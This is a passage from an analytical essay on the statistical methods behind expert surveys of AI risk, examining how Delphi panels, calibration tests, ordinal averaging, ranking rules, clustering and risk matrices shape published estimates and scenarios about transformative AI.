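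Power centralisation is the closest of these risks to concentrated control, although its definition also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Experts thought it harder to fix than competition. They estimated that mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe by about 7 percentage points for power centralisation and 10 for competition. Saeri and colleagues point out that larger risks may fall more because there is more to reduce, but power centralisation started higher and fell less. One panellist called it "stubbornly persistent" because the companies that build AI are also the best placed to profit from it. Another thought that addressing competition would take only a little coordination, perhaps through an insurance company jointly owned by the developers. The two risks had mostly different raters and the error ranges are wide, so the difference is only weak evidence.

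#### What "catastrophic" meant

The percentages sound alarming, and they depend heavily on the rubric. It puts a loss of $100 billion, about 0.1% of what the world produces in a year, in the same row as a million deaths. LEAP's experts, who were asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, put the chance of one by 2030 at 0.3%.

Several panellists complained about how they were asked to measure harm. One calculated that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic, even if AI was making most people better off. Another asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI. Saeri and colleagues had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some risks already caused that much damage every year. The change left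 no level for a loss of $50 billion.

Another panellist apparently divided the $100 billion by five years and treated $20 billion a year as the threshold. On that reading, AI-assisted cyberattacks and scams had already crossed it. An expert who pictured a single disaster would give a much lower probability. In a hypothetical split, if 15% of the experts added up losses and answered 90%, while the other 85% pictured one event and answered 9%, the average would be 21%, almost exactly the published figure for weapons and cyberattacks.

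Readers also cannot add the risks together. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if all 18 described the same disaster. The truth is probably closer to 10% than the list suggests, because some of the risks cause others. One panellist attributed a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot largely to competition between developers, but another panellist could have attributed the same death to overreliance.

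*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT team's summary of its paper, says that most risk-governance frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe "intolerable". That conclusion needs a firmer number than the paper provides. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, and warn that small changes to the rubric could move a risk across it.

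The rubric also measures something other than instability, because its worst category for democratic norms includes authoritarian lock-in, a regime that nobody can remove.

#### Who stayed and who changed their minds

Two hundred and fourteen of the experts (79%) completed all three rounds. Losing a fifth of a panel is not unusual for a long survey, but it can create a false impression of convergence. If 80% of a panel answer 4 and 20% answer 1, and the minority leaves because it is tired of being outvoted, the next round will be unanimous although nobody has changed an answer. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so others should be able to compare the first answers of the experts who left with those of the experts who stayed.

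The study reports final ratings but not how far the panel moved between rounds, so the written comments are the best evidence of how experts changed their answers. One expert revised the scores for competition after reading that many severe scenarios began with companies cutting corners on safety. Another raised some ratings for overreliance, believing the rest of the panel had set them too low. Others wrote that they stood by their earlier answers. The form automatically filled in each person's previous ratings, so unchanged answers may reflect conviction or just a wish to finish.

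The feedback can influence a panel. Experts saw AI-generated summaries above their colleagues' comments, and at least one wrote a long rebuttal to a line in a summary. A summary that gives one argument too much space could push everyone in the same direction.

The team tested for consensus only on the ratings of who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for it. Consensus required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to equal it (the supplement says 50%). Of the cases with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% passed, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a median of 5 on a five-point scale means that at least half the panel chose 5, which meets or nearly meets the requirement for answers equal to the median. A median of 3 can occur even when far fewer than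 half the panel chose 3.

### Testing the experts

Organisers can test their experts instead of trusting agreement among them. In the best-known method, from the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts answer calibration questions whose true answers the analysts know or will soon learn. Those who do well get more weight on the study's main questions.

For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of true values will fall below the range, 45% in its lower part, 45% in its upper part and 5% above it. Write p for these expected shares, s for the observed shares and N for the number of questions:

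D = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

A larger D means a worse fit. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance.

| True values out of ten | Below the range | Lower part | Upper part | Above the range | D | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

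B's ranges missed the correct answer six times out of ten, a sign of severe overconfidence. Cooke's method multiplies the calibration score by an information score that rewards narrow ranges, so experts can't score well just by giving very wide ones. B's narrow ranges would raise B's score a little, but not enough to make up for a calibration score about 300 times lower than A's. Analysts usually give experts like B no weight.

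Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, tested the method on 33 studies. They set the weights using 80% of each study's calibration questions and scored the results on the rest. On a measure that combines calibration with information, performance weighting beat a simple average in 26 of the 33 studies. But the advantage came from narrower ranges, and the simple average did better on calibration alone. Cooke's weights may therefore suit someone who needs a precise estimate, though there is a decent argument for treating all experts equally if the main fear is overconfidence.

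The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines testing with discussion. Each expert researches the question alone, then gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. The group then compares anonymous answers and discusses why they differ. The experts don't have to agree. Each makes a second estimate in private, and the analysts combine these.

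Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol*, had 76 people in eight groups predict 14 measurements and events on the Great Barrier Reef. When checked against the results, the groups' combined estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and the second estimates were more accurate than the first. So revision can improve accuracy as well as agreement, at least where participants have relevant data to share.

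### Finding test questions about AI and society

Both methods need questions that resemble the real one, but few such questions exist for the social effects of transformative AI. Each available question tests part of the necessary knowledge.

| Possible test question | What it tests | Why success may not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's best score on an AI benchmark | Knowledge of AI progress | It says nothing about society |
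| The number of coups in the world next year | Knowledge of political violence | AI will probably have caused none of them |
| Job adverts for translators next year | Judgement of how employers respond to AI | It covers one occupation over a few months |
| Jobs lost to an earlier technology over ten years | Economic history | The change was slower, and experts can look up the answer |

The choice of test questions also determines which profession's answers get the most weight. Questions mostly about AI benchmarks would favour machine learning researchers, and questions mostly about coups would favour political scientists. Organisers would in effect be choosing the experts again, even though the weights would appear to reflect measured skill.

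Short tests are also unreliable. Even a perfectly calibrated expert who gives 90% ranges for ten questions has a 7% chance of missing the true answer on at least three. In a panel of 50 such experts, three or four would, on average, look overconfident by chance. For now, a short mixed test is more useful for showing experts how narrow their ranges are before they answer the main questions. Organisers could still publish each profession's test results alongside its answers to the main questions, so that readers can apply their own weights.

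## Combining the answers into group rankings and scenarios

Suppose three experts rate how much damage two conditions would do to social stability, on a scale from 1 to 5. They give condition X ratings of 5, 5 and 1, and condition Y ratings of 4, 4 and 4. Y looks more damaging, with an average of 4 against 3.67 for X. But the numbers are only labels that the organisers chose for ordered categories such as "somewhat" and "greatly". If the organisers decide the top category is bad enough to count as 10, X averages 7 and Y stays at 4, so the order reverses even though no expert has changed an answer.

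### What an average of ratings assumes

Averaging treats every step on the scale as equally large. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, checked three psychology journals and found that every article that analysed ordered answers from such scales treated them as ordinary numbers. Liddell and Kruschke show that this can put two averages in the wrong order, and that averaging over several questions doesn't solve the problem. They recommend ordered-probit models, which estimate from the data where one category ends and the next begins.

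Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, are less worried. They asked people in the United States and Britain to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, then to move sliders to show how far apart they had meant the numbers to be. The researchers scored each person's spacing from 0, where all the steps are equal, to 1, where one step takes up the whole scale. The average was about 0.17, so most people used the scale fairly evenly.

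Kaiser and Lepinteur also re-analysed 73 economics papers on wellbeing. About 25% of the results changed sign under some plausible spacing of the answer categories, and about 60% did under some spacing that kept the categories in order. The relative sizes of effects changed more easily than their signs. For example, the estimated harm from unemployment relative to a loss of income varied a lot even with small changes in spacing.

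Counting the top category as 10 scores 0.56 on their measure, far more uneven than the average person's spacing. But X overtakes Y once the top category is worth more than 5.5, which scores only 0.11, so a much smaller departure from even spacing would reverse Y's lead. Experts may also space "somewhat decrease" and "greatly decrease" quite differently from how the public spaces numbers for life satisfaction.

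Some comparisons hold however the points on the scale are spaced. B can't come out ahead of A if, for every point, at least as many people rate A at or above it as rate B at or above it. The 2022 survey's biggest contrast, between fast takeoff (average 0.88) and slow takeoff (0.20), passes this test if Kilian and colleagues scored the five options 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They published only averages, but under that scoring the two averages sufficiently limit how many people can have chosen each option.

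| Answer at least as bad as... | Fewest who could have said this of fast takeoff | Most who could have said this of slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Second-best option | 88% | 80% |
| Middle option | 84% | 40% |
| Second-worst option | 76% | 27% |
| Worst option | 52% | 20% |

Fast takeoff is ahead in every row, so respondents as a group rated it worse than slow takeoff however one numbers the options. The order of centralised diffusion (0.75) and decentralised diffusion (0.40) could depend on the numbering. Up to 25% of respondents could have given centralised diffusion the best possible rating while nobody gave it to decentralised diffusion. In that case, a coding with a very large gap between the best rating and the next one would reverse the order. This case is extreme, but only the full counts could rule it out.

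The severity averages in the 2025 Delphi study depend on coding too. Saeri and colleagues numbered their levels of harm from 1 to 5, although level 5 starts at $100 billion in losses and level 2 at $10,000. With this coding, dangerous capabilities and competition between developers tie. If level 5 counted as 10, dangerous capabilities would lead by 4.57 to 4.32, because experts gave it a higher chance of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe doesn't depend on how the levels are numbered, so it is the better figure to compare.

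### Turning individual rankings into a group ranking

Organisers can avoid the spacing problem by using only the order of each expert's answers. They then need a rule for combining the orders. With the Borda count, an item on a list of n gets n − 1 points from each expert who ranks it first, n − 2 from each who ranks it second, and so on down to 0. The group ranks the items by total points. With pairwise majority, the group ranks A above B if more experts put A above B than B above A.

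Pairwise majority can fail to produce a ranking at all. Suppose three experts rank three conditions from most to least destabilising:

| | Most destabilising | Middle | Least destabilising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Fast takeoff | Concentrated control | Arms race |
| Expert 2 | Concentrated control | Arms race | Fast takeoff |
| Expert 3 | Arms race | Fast takeoff | Concentrated control |

Two of the three experts rank fast takeoff above concentrated control, two rank concentrated control above an arms race, and two rank an arms race above fast takeoff, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The Borda count gives every condition 3 points, and a tie seems a fair description of this panel.

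The Borda count has a different weakness, which is that whoever writes the list of conditions can affect which one comes first. Suppose three of five experts rank fast takeoff first, concentrated control second and an arms race third, while the other two rank concentrated control first, an arms race second and fast takeoff third. Concentrated control wins with 7 points to fast takeoff's 6, although most of the panel thinks fast takeoff is worse. If the organisers drop the arms race from the list, fast takeoff wins by 3 points to 2, even though nobody has changed their mind about the two remaining conditions.

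In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule avoids every problem of this kind. His theorem covers rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more items into a consistent group ranking. No such rule can meet all of these requirements:

- If every expert ranks A above B, so does the group.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each expert orders those two.
- No single expert's ranking always becomes the group's ranking.

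Group rankings can still be meaningful. If nearly all the experts agree, any sensible rule will give nearly the same result. Cycles can't arise if the conditions lie along a line, such as takeoff speeds from slow to fast, and each expert considers one speed the most destabilising and the others less so the further they are from it. This requires an odd number of experts, to avoid ties. The risk of cycles is greater when organisers mix conditions from different dimensions, as in the table above.

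Arrow's theorem also covers only methods that use just the order of the items. Averages of ratings or probabilities use the size of the gaps between scores too, so they break the second requirement as stated. They do meet a looser version of it, because the group's order of A and B depends only on the scores experts give those two. Dropping a third condition can't reverse that order unless experts change their scores. But averaging ratings again assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. Arrow was thinking about preferences, where no outside fact decides which ranking is right. Experts who rank conditions by their effects are estimating those effects, so a cycle may just mean that the panel doesn't know enough to put the conditions in order.

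### Agreement and opposed camps

Kendall's W measures how closely a set of rankings agree. Take m experts who each rank n items, add up the ranks each item receives, and let S be the sum of the squared distances between these totals and their mean. Then:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 if all the experts give the same ranking and 0 if every item has the same total. In the cycle above every total is 6, so W is 0.

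A low W can mean confusion or a sharp division. Suppose 12 of 20 experts rank concentrated control, a multipolar world and open-source AI in that order, and the other 8 rank them in reverse. The totals are 36, 40 and 44, so S is 32 and W is 0.04. If 20 people ranked the three at random, W would be slightly higher on average, at 0.05. Yet these experts agree perfectly within each camp, and researchers could find out what divides them. Perhaps one camp imagined a reckless laboratory and the other a responsible one.

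An average rating hides divisions among experts in the same way, because opposite answers cancel out. A scenario writer who sees only the average might leave out a condition that every expert considers important.

### General morphological analysis

Organisers who want scenarios instead of a ranking can use general morphological analysis (GMA), the method behind the 2022 survey. Analysts check every pair of conditions from different dimensions and discard the pairs that can't occur together, along with any combination of conditions that contains one of those pairs.

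Discarding contradictory pairs of conditions can shrink a long list of combinations quickly. The 2022 framework allows 15,116,544 combinations. Under its definitions, "low capability" means AI hardly improves, while a fast takeoff produces superintelligence, so the two contradict each other. Capability and takeoff have four conditions each, which makes 16 pairs, and every combination contains exactly one of them. Discarding the contradictory pair therefore removes a sixteenth of the combinations, or 944,784.

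Kilian and colleagues adapted the method to rely heavily on survey scores. They averaged the answers for each condition, removed inconsistent pairs of conditions, and averaged the impact scores and the likelihood scores within each remaining pair. They then used a clustering program to sort the pairs into four groups and wrote a scenario for each group.

Their count of 1,120 remaining pairs is more than the published conditions can form. The 46 conditions in the table of results make 1,035 pairs, and the 47 usually mentioned in the text make 1,081. The calculation most likely included three superintelligence conditions, which the appendix defines and the network analysis uses but the table of results omits. Including them gives 1,119 pairs of conditions from different dimensions, one fewer than the published count.

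If that explanation is right, the consistency check removed almost nothing of substance. It would have dropped pairs that matched a condition with itself or with another from the same dimension, but kept pairs such as low capability with a fast takeoff. The only example Kilian and colleagues give of an inconsistent pair is a condition paired with itself.

#### What the clustering did

The program used k-means, which sorts points into however many groups the user chooses. It starts with that many centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until little changes. Kilian and colleagues chose four groups, so the survey didn't show that there are four plausible futures. They point out that a user can ask for as few as two groups or as many as ten.

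K-means also groups pairs with similar scores, whether or not they describe similar worlds. Two pairs of conditions show the problem:

| Pair | Average impact | Average likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff and cooperation | 0.505 | 0.41 |
| Slow takeoff and an arms race | 0.530 | 0.50 |

These are nearly opposite futures, but the program sees two close neighbours. Kilian and colleagues report that the process separated the values from lowest to highest, and their scenarios run in much the same way:

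- **Balancing Act:** AI develops slowly, spreads widely and takes more than 40 years to reach a high level, as countries turn inward.
- **Accelerating Change:** Large technology companies gain power from rapid but anticipated progress.
- **Shadow Intelligent Networks:** Networks of individually limited AI agents become powerful together.
- **Emergence:** A secretive programme outside the West achieves a fast takeoff during an arms race.

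These scenarios may still be useful, because Kilian and colleagues added a good deal of their own knowledge and some combinations are less familiar, such as good safety standards in a world of competing monopolies. But they are best judged as the work of informed writers, since the clustering gives little independent reason to think that the conditions in each scenario belong together.

### Likelihoods that don't add up

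To illustrate the pairing, Kilian and colleagues combine AGI, which has a likelihood score of 0.51, with a competitive takeoff, which has 0.55, and give the pair the average, 0.53. If these scores are probabilities, the joint probability can't exceed 0.51, the probability of AGI. It would be 0.51 × 0.55 = 0.28 if the two were independent, and could be as low as 0.06 if they were not.

The error grows as a scenario adds conditions. Emergence includes a fast takeoff (0.45), centralised diffusion (0.38), a timeline under 20 years (0.42), an Asia-Pacific developer (0.54) and an arms race (0.67). Their average is 0.49, but the combination can't be more probable than its least probable part, 0.38. If the five were independent, the combination would have a probability of about 0.026. They probably aren't independent, since an arms race might encourage both secrecy and speed, so the true probability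 could be well above 0.026. Kilian and colleagues call the scenario "somewhat unlikely", which is much too high an estimate if each score is a probability.

The scores for competing conditions also don't add up to 1. The scores for the three timelines are 0.42, 0.66 and 0.43, which total 1.51. The periods overlap by a few years in the published definitions, but that could explain the excess only if respondents put about half of all the probability on those years. The scores for the four types of developer total 1.99, although only one type would be first.

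These totals are close to what a panel would get by giving every condition the middle score of 0.5, which adds up to 1.5 for three conditions and 2 for four. The average likelihood across all 46 conditions is 0.54. So a score probably shows whether respondents found a condition more or less believable than a neutral answer, not how often they would expect it to happen.

Kilian and colleagues offer roughly that defence. They aimed to map plausible futures and told respondents to judge each condition independently. In *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, the call for participants also explained likelihood as "plausibility". Several rival conditions can all be plausible, just as a detective can have three plausible suspects for a crime that one person committed.

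The defence explains the totals, but it doesn't justify averaging the scores of two conditions to rate them as a pair. If one condition is plausible and the other is far-fetched, the two together shouldn't be rated fairly plausible. The definitions make low capability with a fast takeoff impossible, yet averaging gives that pair 0.36, more than the 0.33 for a slow takeoff on its own.

Kilian and colleagues also sometimes treat their results as probabilities rather than plausibility ratings. They compare their timelines with earlier surveys, report the 20–40 year timeline "at 66 percent", and describe it in a caption as having almost 70 percent probability. Respondents had also chosen between percentage bands, so some of them surely thought they were giving probabilities.

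The call for participants mentioned a better method, which was to replace the averages with conditional probabilities. Organisers would ask how likely a competitive takeoff is if AGI is developed, then multiply the answer by the probability of AGI to get the probability of both. An answer of 0.6 would give 0.51 × 0.6 = 0.31. This requires a separate question for each of the 981 pairs across the 14 dimensions, but a small workshop could do it only for the pairs that matter most to its scenarios.

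### What the correlations measure

Kilian and colleagues report very strong correlations between dimensions. The highest is 0.994, between the dominant class of risk and the main technical safety risk. The correlation between race dynamics and the type of developer is 0.993. They interpret these correlations as signs that the dimensions are interdependent, so a change in one could affect another.

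Kilian and colleagues say that they averaged the condition scores within each dimension, but they don't say what cases they then calculated the correlations across. A correlation needs a set of cases, as when height and weight are correlated across people. Nobody has observed any AI futures, so the cases here must be survey answers of some kind.

One possibility is that the cases were respondents. A correlation would then show that people who gave high scores on one dimension also gave high scores on another, which can happen just because some people give high scores to everything. Let T be the variance of this general tendency and S the variance of people's separate opinions about each condition. If those opinions are unrelated, averaging k conditions in each dimension gives:

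correlation between two dimensions = T / (T + S/k)

If T and S are equal, two single conditions have a correlation of 0.5, and two dimensions of four conditions each have a correlation of 0.8, because averaging removes much of what people thought about particular conditions and leaves their general tendency. But averaging can hardly explain a correlation of 0.994. With three conditions per dimension, T would have to be about 55 times as large as S, which would mean people had almost no separate opinions about particular conditions.

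The figures more likely come from a few summary numbers, such as averages for groups of respondents. Extreme correlations are easy to get from very few points. With only three points, two unrelated sets of normally distributed numbers will have a correlation beyond ±0.99 about 9% of the time, and 14 dimensions make 91 pairs.

Neither possibility would show that the conditions themselves are linked. Respondents who expect a fast takeoff may also expect AGI soon, which is useful to know about their beliefs, but it doesn't show that speeding up one would speed up the other.

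The network analysis has the same limitation. Kilian and colleagues connected conditions whose scores were correlated and found two communities, one leaning towards fast takeoff and centralised AI and the other towards slower or more distributed outcomes. The 16 listed conditions with published impact scores in the fast, centralised community scored from 0.53 to 0.88, while the 17 in the other community scored from 0.12 to 0.56. The program had in effect separated the conditions respondents considered bad from those they considered good, which the averages already showed.

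Other survey researchers are more careful about this distinction. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) reports a survey in Germany and China in which each participant rated 15 of 71 possible AI developments. The analysis treats a person's average rating across topics as a characteristic of that person, which can be compared with their other characteristics. The researchers also dropped their question about risk to society because the answers were so strongly correlated with those about personal risk. *Risky Business* warns that factor analysis of ordered ratings, a way of finding groups of related items, can produce artefacts, with serious consequences when people act on them.

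### Impact and likelihood on one grid

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Analysts place each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour shows the risk's priority. Kilian and colleagues extended this kind of matrix to many dimensions.

The risk analyst Tony Cox made the best-known criticism of risk matrices in 2008, arguing that they can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes and rate a smaller risk above a larger one. According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), Cox found the worst problems where likely risks tend to be mild and severe ones unlikely, in which case a matrix can do worse than choosing at random.

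Here is how that can happen. Suppose likelihood and impact both run from 0 to 1, the true size of a risk is one times the other, and the matrix splits each scale at 0.5. It rates a risk "low" if both values are below 0.5 and "medium" if one of them is above. Now take risks whose likelihood and impact always add up to 0.75:

| Likelihood | Impact | Rating | True size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.30 | Low | 0.135 |
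| 0.35 | 0.40 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | Medium | 0.090 |

Every "medium" risk of this kind is smaller than every "low" one, so someone who trusted the matrix would always prioritize the wrong risk. This worst case does not apply to the 2022 results, because average impact and average likelihood have a slightly positive correlation, about 0.16, across the 46 conditions.

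The survey's impact scale causes another problem because it runs from good to bad instead of from harmless to terrible. When Kilian and colleagues call Balancing Act a "low impact" future, readers can't tell whether it would help society or barely affect it. Multiplying likelihood by impact also makes no sense on such a scale, because a condition with no effect would score 0.5 instead of 0.

JPT's *Risk management* reviews 30 papers that promote and use risk matrices. It lists further defects, including range compression and centring bias (the tendency to avoid the ends of a scale), but notes that some of the flaws can be corrected. One partial remedy is to give the categories definite meanings, as the British government does in its National Risk Register, where each likelihood category covers a range of probabilities five times higher than the one below.

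People usually defend matrices as practical, because a group can fill one in during a single meeting and anyone can read the result. Rowe, Miniter and Norman (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Cyber Assessment Methodologies*, compare rating methods in general to a ruler, which can show whether a person is growing even if it is very inaccurate. This is a decent argument for relying on the broad patterns in the 2022 scores, but not on the small differences.

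### The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) also used morphological analysis in *Advanced AI*, but without a survey. They work at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Their five scenarios (The Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff) differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is.

The Centre for Future Generations explains that the team began with 25 factors and kept nine. Each is a yes-or-no statement with a fairly exact definition. For instance, there is a "clear front-runner" if one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. Nine statements allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team removed those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and wrote a year-by-year draft of each. Twenty outside experts then reviewed the drafts.

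The four published rules for removing combinations leave 210 of the 512, so the team did most of the narrowing by its own judgement. Some of the rules are also debatable. One excludes futures that have a clear front-runner and no international agreement if the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. The team considered this combination contradictory, but by its own definitions it would occur if a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone else.

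A second rule excluded futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, exist without large-scale misuse. The team said it didn't think such futures were unlikely, but considered misuse more relevant to policy. That is reasonable for a planning exercise, but the absence of a harmless open-weight future isn't evidence that experts consider one improbable.

The list of 25 factors included a fast takeoff, defined as going from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month. The team dropped it from the core nine because it thought the main effect would be a higher chance of misaligned AI. In the 2022 survey, fast takeoff had the highest impact score. The team's selection differed from that ranking because the team wanted factors that were causally separate and that policymakers could act on.

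Asking experts to review whole storylines had a clear advantage over averaging scores for separate conditions. The team originally assumed that an arms race would lead to war. Reviewers suggested that rival powers might instead settle into a long standoff, and the final version includes both endings.

The Plateau also has two endings. In A Bright Winter, progress stalls, and people have time to adjust to the benefits of cheap, widely available AI. In Decentralised Mayhem, a big training run succeeds, a rival company releases a similar model, and people use altered copies for a wave of cyberattacks. AI is decentralised in both endings, but only one is stable. A respondent to the 2022 survey would have had to cover both with a single rating of decentralised diffusion.

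The team considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it, to keep the discussion on what each future would require of policymakers. This avoided the arithmetic problems of 2022, but it also means that nobody can score the scenarios or see how far the 20 experts disagreed. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* takes a similar approach, combining six critical uncertainties into five futures using research and expert judgement. Its scenarios leave out new government policies so that officials can test their own against each future.

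### Reporting the results

A survey report should give the number of people who chose each answer. This invented example shows 40 experts' views on two conditions. The averages measure damage, so a higher number means less stability.

| Expected effect on stability | Concentrated control | Monopolisation by technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| Greatly increase | 11 | 0 |
| Somewhat increase | 3 | 4 |
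| No effect | 2 | 12 |
| Somewhat decrease | 3 | 22 |
| Greatly decrease | 21 | 2 |
| **Average with equal steps (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2)** | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| **Average with larger end steps (−3, −1, 0, 1, 3)** | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| **Median answer** | Greatly decrease | Somewhat decrease |

Monopolisation looks slightly worse than concentrated control when the steps between answers are equal, but the order reverses when the steps at the ends are larger. The percentage of the panel expecting less stability doesn't separate them either, because it is 60% for both. The real difference is in the counts, which show that experts mostly agree about monopolisation but are deeply divided about concentrated control.

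The median is worth reporting alongside the counts because renumbering the categories can't change which answer is in the middle. But it can't replace the counts, because it doesn't show that 11 experts think concentrated control would greatly increase stability. For rankings, organisers can publish how many experts put each condition above each of the others, which would reveal a cycle or a narrow majority. If W is low, they should look for groups of experts with similar rankings and calculate W again within each group.

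Organisers should also try several codings and report which conclusions stay the same. Rowe and colleagues at the MITRE Corporation, whose toolkit supplied the 2022 survey's likelihood scale, propose a way to include experts' doubts about their ratings. Each expert marks a rating as certain, uncertain by one point in either direction, or more likely to be too high or too low. A computer then draws many possible sets of ratings and ranks the items each time. In one of their examples, a possible cyberattack had a priority score of 1.625 on the original ratings, but the simulated scores ranged from about 1.2 to 2.6.

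Someone repeating the 2022 survey could do the same for AI conditions, varying the spacing of the scale and redrawing the sample of respondents. They could then report how often each condition ranked among the five most destabilising. This would show scenario writers whether a condition scoring 0.75 belongs above one scoring 0.71, or whether the two swap places in almost half of the runs.
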